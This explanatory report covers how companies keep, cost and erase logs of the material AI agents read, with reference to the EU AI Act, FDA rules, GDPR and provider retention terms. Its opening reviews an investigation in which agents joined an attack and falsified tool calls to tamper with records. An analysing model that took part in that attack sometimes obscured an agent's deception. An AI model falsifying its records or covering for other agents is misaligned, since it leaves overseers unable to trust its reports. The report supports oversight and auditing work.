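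Investigators can only use a reliable log if they are allowed to see it. Shortly after the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies have independent researchers lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted, and the investigators at OpenAI got some of that access.

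| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, with no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
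| Searches of the training data | No searches, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and cut off its own researchers' access to it, so the investigators couldn't rerun it to test why its agents joined the attack.

OpenAI also set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. It redacted details of how it had trained and used the internal model, along with some quantities. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

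Critics of these terms object that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated controls its scope, data and redactions. They also point out that the company can choose not to invite the same people back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

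GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of that analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They saw no evidence that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They could hardly have read the transcripts themselves in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. Giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model would have been a useful check.

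OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice, though the original plan was for only two days. Without the third visit, the report would have missed that agents had tampered with the record by falsifying tool calls. The investigators discovered this only after OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts. OpenAI could have refused to supply them, which is the best argument against leaving access to the company's discretion.

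Some critics therefore want a law that gives investigators access after serious incidents, as happens with transport accidents. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so such a law would also have to stop companies from deleting the records in the meantime.

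## What limits are there on keeping the originals?

The best policy for a reviewer would be to permanently keep everything an agent reads. Nobody at the wholesaler had reason to think the Leeds message was special until the customer complained.

But an agent's inputs contain customers' names and addresses, other companies' prices, and sometimes a password pasted into an email. A full archive puts all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can find it. Some of the material belongs to other people. A supplier's contract may require the wholesaler to destroy confidential documents when the contract ends, and the licence for a paid market report may let the agent read it but not let the wholesaler keep a permanent copy.

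### What storage costs

Storage also costs money, although for text this is usually the smallest problem. Most of the text in a simple log is repeated, because the log saves each call's full input, which includes the customer's first message at every step.

Suppose the wholesaler's agents do 1,000 runs a day, with ten model calls in each. Every run starts with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions and delivery terms, and each call adds 4,000 tokens of new material. Assume 4 bytes per token, which is about right for English. The inputs of the ten calls then add up to:

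10 × 20,000 + 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 420,000 tokens

That is 1.68 MB per run. The harness could instead store each item once and save an ordered list of pointers for each call.

| What the harness stores | Tokens per run | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| The full input of every call | 420,000 | 613 GB |
| Each item once per run | 60,000 | 88 GB |
| Each item once, with the shared text stored once for all runs | 40,000 | 58 GB |

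At 50 bytes each, the pointers add only about 1 GB a year, so the last arrangement saves roughly 90% of the space. If storage costs $0.02 per GB per month, keeping a year of logs costs about $12 a month under the first arrangement and just over $1 under the last. That difference hardly matters to the wholesaler, but a company with a million runs a day would save about $11,000 a month. If each run also included ten screenshots at 500 kB each, the images would take 1.8 TB a year, about thirty times as much as the text.

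Storing each item once also makes deletion much easier. If the customer's message is in ten saved inputs, whoever has to delete it must find all ten.

### Does the law require companies to keep what an agent read?

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that ships and holds orders probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants usually would be.

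*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record "events" automatically over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

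None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and is now 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 doesn't expressly require most systems to keep the material they read. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and then only the data that led to a match. That suggests "events" doesn't automatically include inputs. A log could show that an agent opened a job application at 09:30 and rejected it at 09:31, without including the application itself. Nobody could tell from that log whether the agent had misread the applicant's qualifications.

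One can reasonably argue that a log like this falls short, because it has to help identify risks. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, treats a log of the model's inferences as a way to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, which is hard to do if the inputs weren't kept. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that even inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Both are interpretations, and neither comes from a regulator. A company that wants to be able to check its agent's readings should keep the inputs for that reason, even while it's unclear whether Article 12 requires them.

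A much older American rule, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, part of 21 CFR Part 11, covers changes to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, for example from drug makers. A secure, time-stamped audit trail must record every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

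Buta, in a blog post for the industry society ISPE, complains that many teams think they comply once they log who changed what and when. Suppose the Leeds note were a regulated record, and the reviewer typed her correction over "Customer wants all orders held." A log entry reading "note 1 edited by reviewer, 19 January" would show who edited the note and when, but the change would break the rule because the old wording would be gone. The rule covers the note's history, but it doesn't require the company to keep the email behind the note unless the email is itself a record the FDA requires.

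### When the customer asks for erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can require a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. The UK kept this right after leaving the EU, so it also covers a shopkeeper in Leeds. Exceptions include data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The wholesaler therefore has a good reason to keep the Leeds message while the complaint could still lead to a claim, but may have no reason to keep it after that.

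Erasure conflicts with tamper-evident storage, which is designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Regulators have considered the same conflict in blockchains, which are hash chains with copies held by many parties. The main guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Parts of it don't cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the reasoning is still useful for agent logs. Under the guidelines, a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, and it must plan for deletion when it designs the system. If it doesn't need such strong protection against changes, the EDPB recommends other tools.

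Under the same guidance, a hash of personal data is itself personal data, even if the company mixes a long random value, called a salt, into the text before hashing. Once the company deletes both the original and the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash function stays secure. The EDPB still advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain if a company can avoid it.

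If the wholesaler deletes the Leeds message but keeps the hash and the salt, a reviewer can still use them to check the customer's own copy of the email if she forwards it later. This works only because the hash is still connected to what she wrote, and that connection also makes the hash her personal data. If the wholesaler deletes the salt too, the connection is gone, and the reviewer can no longer check her copy.

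### Four ways to remove or restrict a source

Deleting the message and keeping a hash is one of several options. The table shows which questions about the Leeds order a reviewer could still answer with each option, assuming the company keeps the links between the items in its record.

| Method | Did the agent misread the message? | Is the customer's own copy what the agent received? | Which later steps used the message? |
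|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it, but keep the hash and salt | Only if somebody supplies a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypt it under its own key, then destroy the key | No | No | Yes |
| Redact part of it, with a visible marker | Depends on what is missing | Only for the words that remain | Yes |
| Keep it, but restrict access | Yes, for authorised reviewers | Yes | Yes |

Encrypting each message under a separate key helps most with backups. If the wholesaler has copies of a message on five backup systems, it can make all of them unreadable by destroying one key. The hash chain still works if the wholesaler computed the hashes from the encrypted text. But the EDPB counts encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that destroying the key protects it only until somebody breaks the encryption, or not at all if the key has already leaked. Deletion is safer when the wholesaler can reach every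 copy.

Redaction can preserve most of a message's value. Removing the customer's name and phone number from the bottom of the email would leave the whole instruction readable. If the wholesaler removed the place name instead, the reviewer would see:

> Ship the [removed] order now. Hold the rest until I confirm.

She could still tell that "all orders held" was wrong, because the customer wanted one order shipped, but she couldn't tell which one. If somebody had cut the whole first sentence without leaving a marker, only "Hold the rest until I confirm" would remain, and the agent's note would look like a fair reading.

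Redaction also changes the hash and usually shifts the text after the marker, so the company should store the redacted text as a new version with its own hash and anchors. The record should show that the agent read the earlier version.

Restricting access to the originals keeps them available to answer any later question. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an example. By default, no employee can read the customer conversations that Anthropic retains for safety monitoring. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each access. The wholesaler could protect its archive similarly. However, access controls don't satisfy a valid request for erasure, because the data is still there.

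### Copies inside the notes

Deleting message 1 wouldn't remove the customer's words from the wholesaler's record. The note's anchor, in the standard format, contains the entire message, split into the quotation "Hold the rest until I confirm." and the text before it, "Ship the Leeds order now. " The reviewer's correction also restates what the customer wanted, and any summary the agent wrote may too.

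A reviewer can find these copies through the same provenance links she uses to trace the damage from a bad note, then delete or rewrite each item that still contains personal data. The company should also leave an entry such as "Message 1, erased on 3 March on request", without the customer's name. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the company erased the message or the agent never received it.

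### What the model provider keeps

A company without its own copy may hope that the model's provider still has one. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Service | How long the provider keeps the content |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | 30 days by default, plus abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, stored conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
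| Anthropic, Messages API with most models | Not retained by default |
| Anthropic, its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the transcripts |

There are exceptions, such as content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, which the company may keep for up to two years. The documents also don't always agree. An older help page, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. A company that depends on a particular retention period should therefore check its contract.

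The agent misread the Leeds message on 12 January, and the complaint came on 19 January. A provider that kept content for 30 days would still have had the message then, but not after 11 February, so the wholesaler couldn't have used it to search for orders awaiting confirmation in the spring. Even within the 30 days, the wholesaler may have no way to retrieve the text if the provider keeps logs to detect abuse rather than as an archive for customers.

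Many businesses want their providers to keep even less. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models in June 2026 because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. Companies in regulated industries objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic offered eligible customers Fable 5.1 with no retention until it could release a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's documentation still lists 30 days for the model unless the company expressly authorises otherwise.

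Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request, with narrow exceptions. This protects confidentiality, but it can make the operator's log the only record of what the agent read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes customers investigating safety alerts with information from their own systems, so a customer that has logged nothing will have little to investigate with.

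When the provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the operator can't keep the full reasoning. The operator can still save the full input, the tool calls and the output, which matter more for finding a misreading.

### Deciding what to keep in full

The simplest way to avoid storing sensitive material is not to give it to the agent. If the order agent doesn't need customers' phone numbers, the harness can remove them before the model reads the message. The stored source is then less sensitive and still exactly matches what the model received.

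For the rest, the decision should depend mainly on how much harm a wrong judgement could do and whether anyone could undo it. If the agent files a newsletter in the wrong folder, somebody can move it. If it leaves a shop without stock for a week, the shop loses sales it can't recover and may want compensation.

But the stakes are often unclear when the agent reads a message, so the wholesaler could decide what to keep in two stages. It might keep every source in full for 60 days, if most complaints arrive within that time. After that, it would keep only the sources behind judgements that were costly or hard to reverse, such as cancelled orders and refused credit, for as long as someone might dispute those judgements. It could also keep a small random sample of the other sources, with personal details removed, so that a reviewer can estimate how often the agent misreads routine messages. It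 would delete the rest. A company with a high-risk system under the AI Act would also have to keep its logs for at least six months.

Under this policy, the Leeds message would have been in the archive when the customer complained a week later. The complaint would have justified keeping the message beyond the 60 days. Once the dispute was over and no claim was possible, the wholesaler could delete it, along with the copy in the note's anchor.
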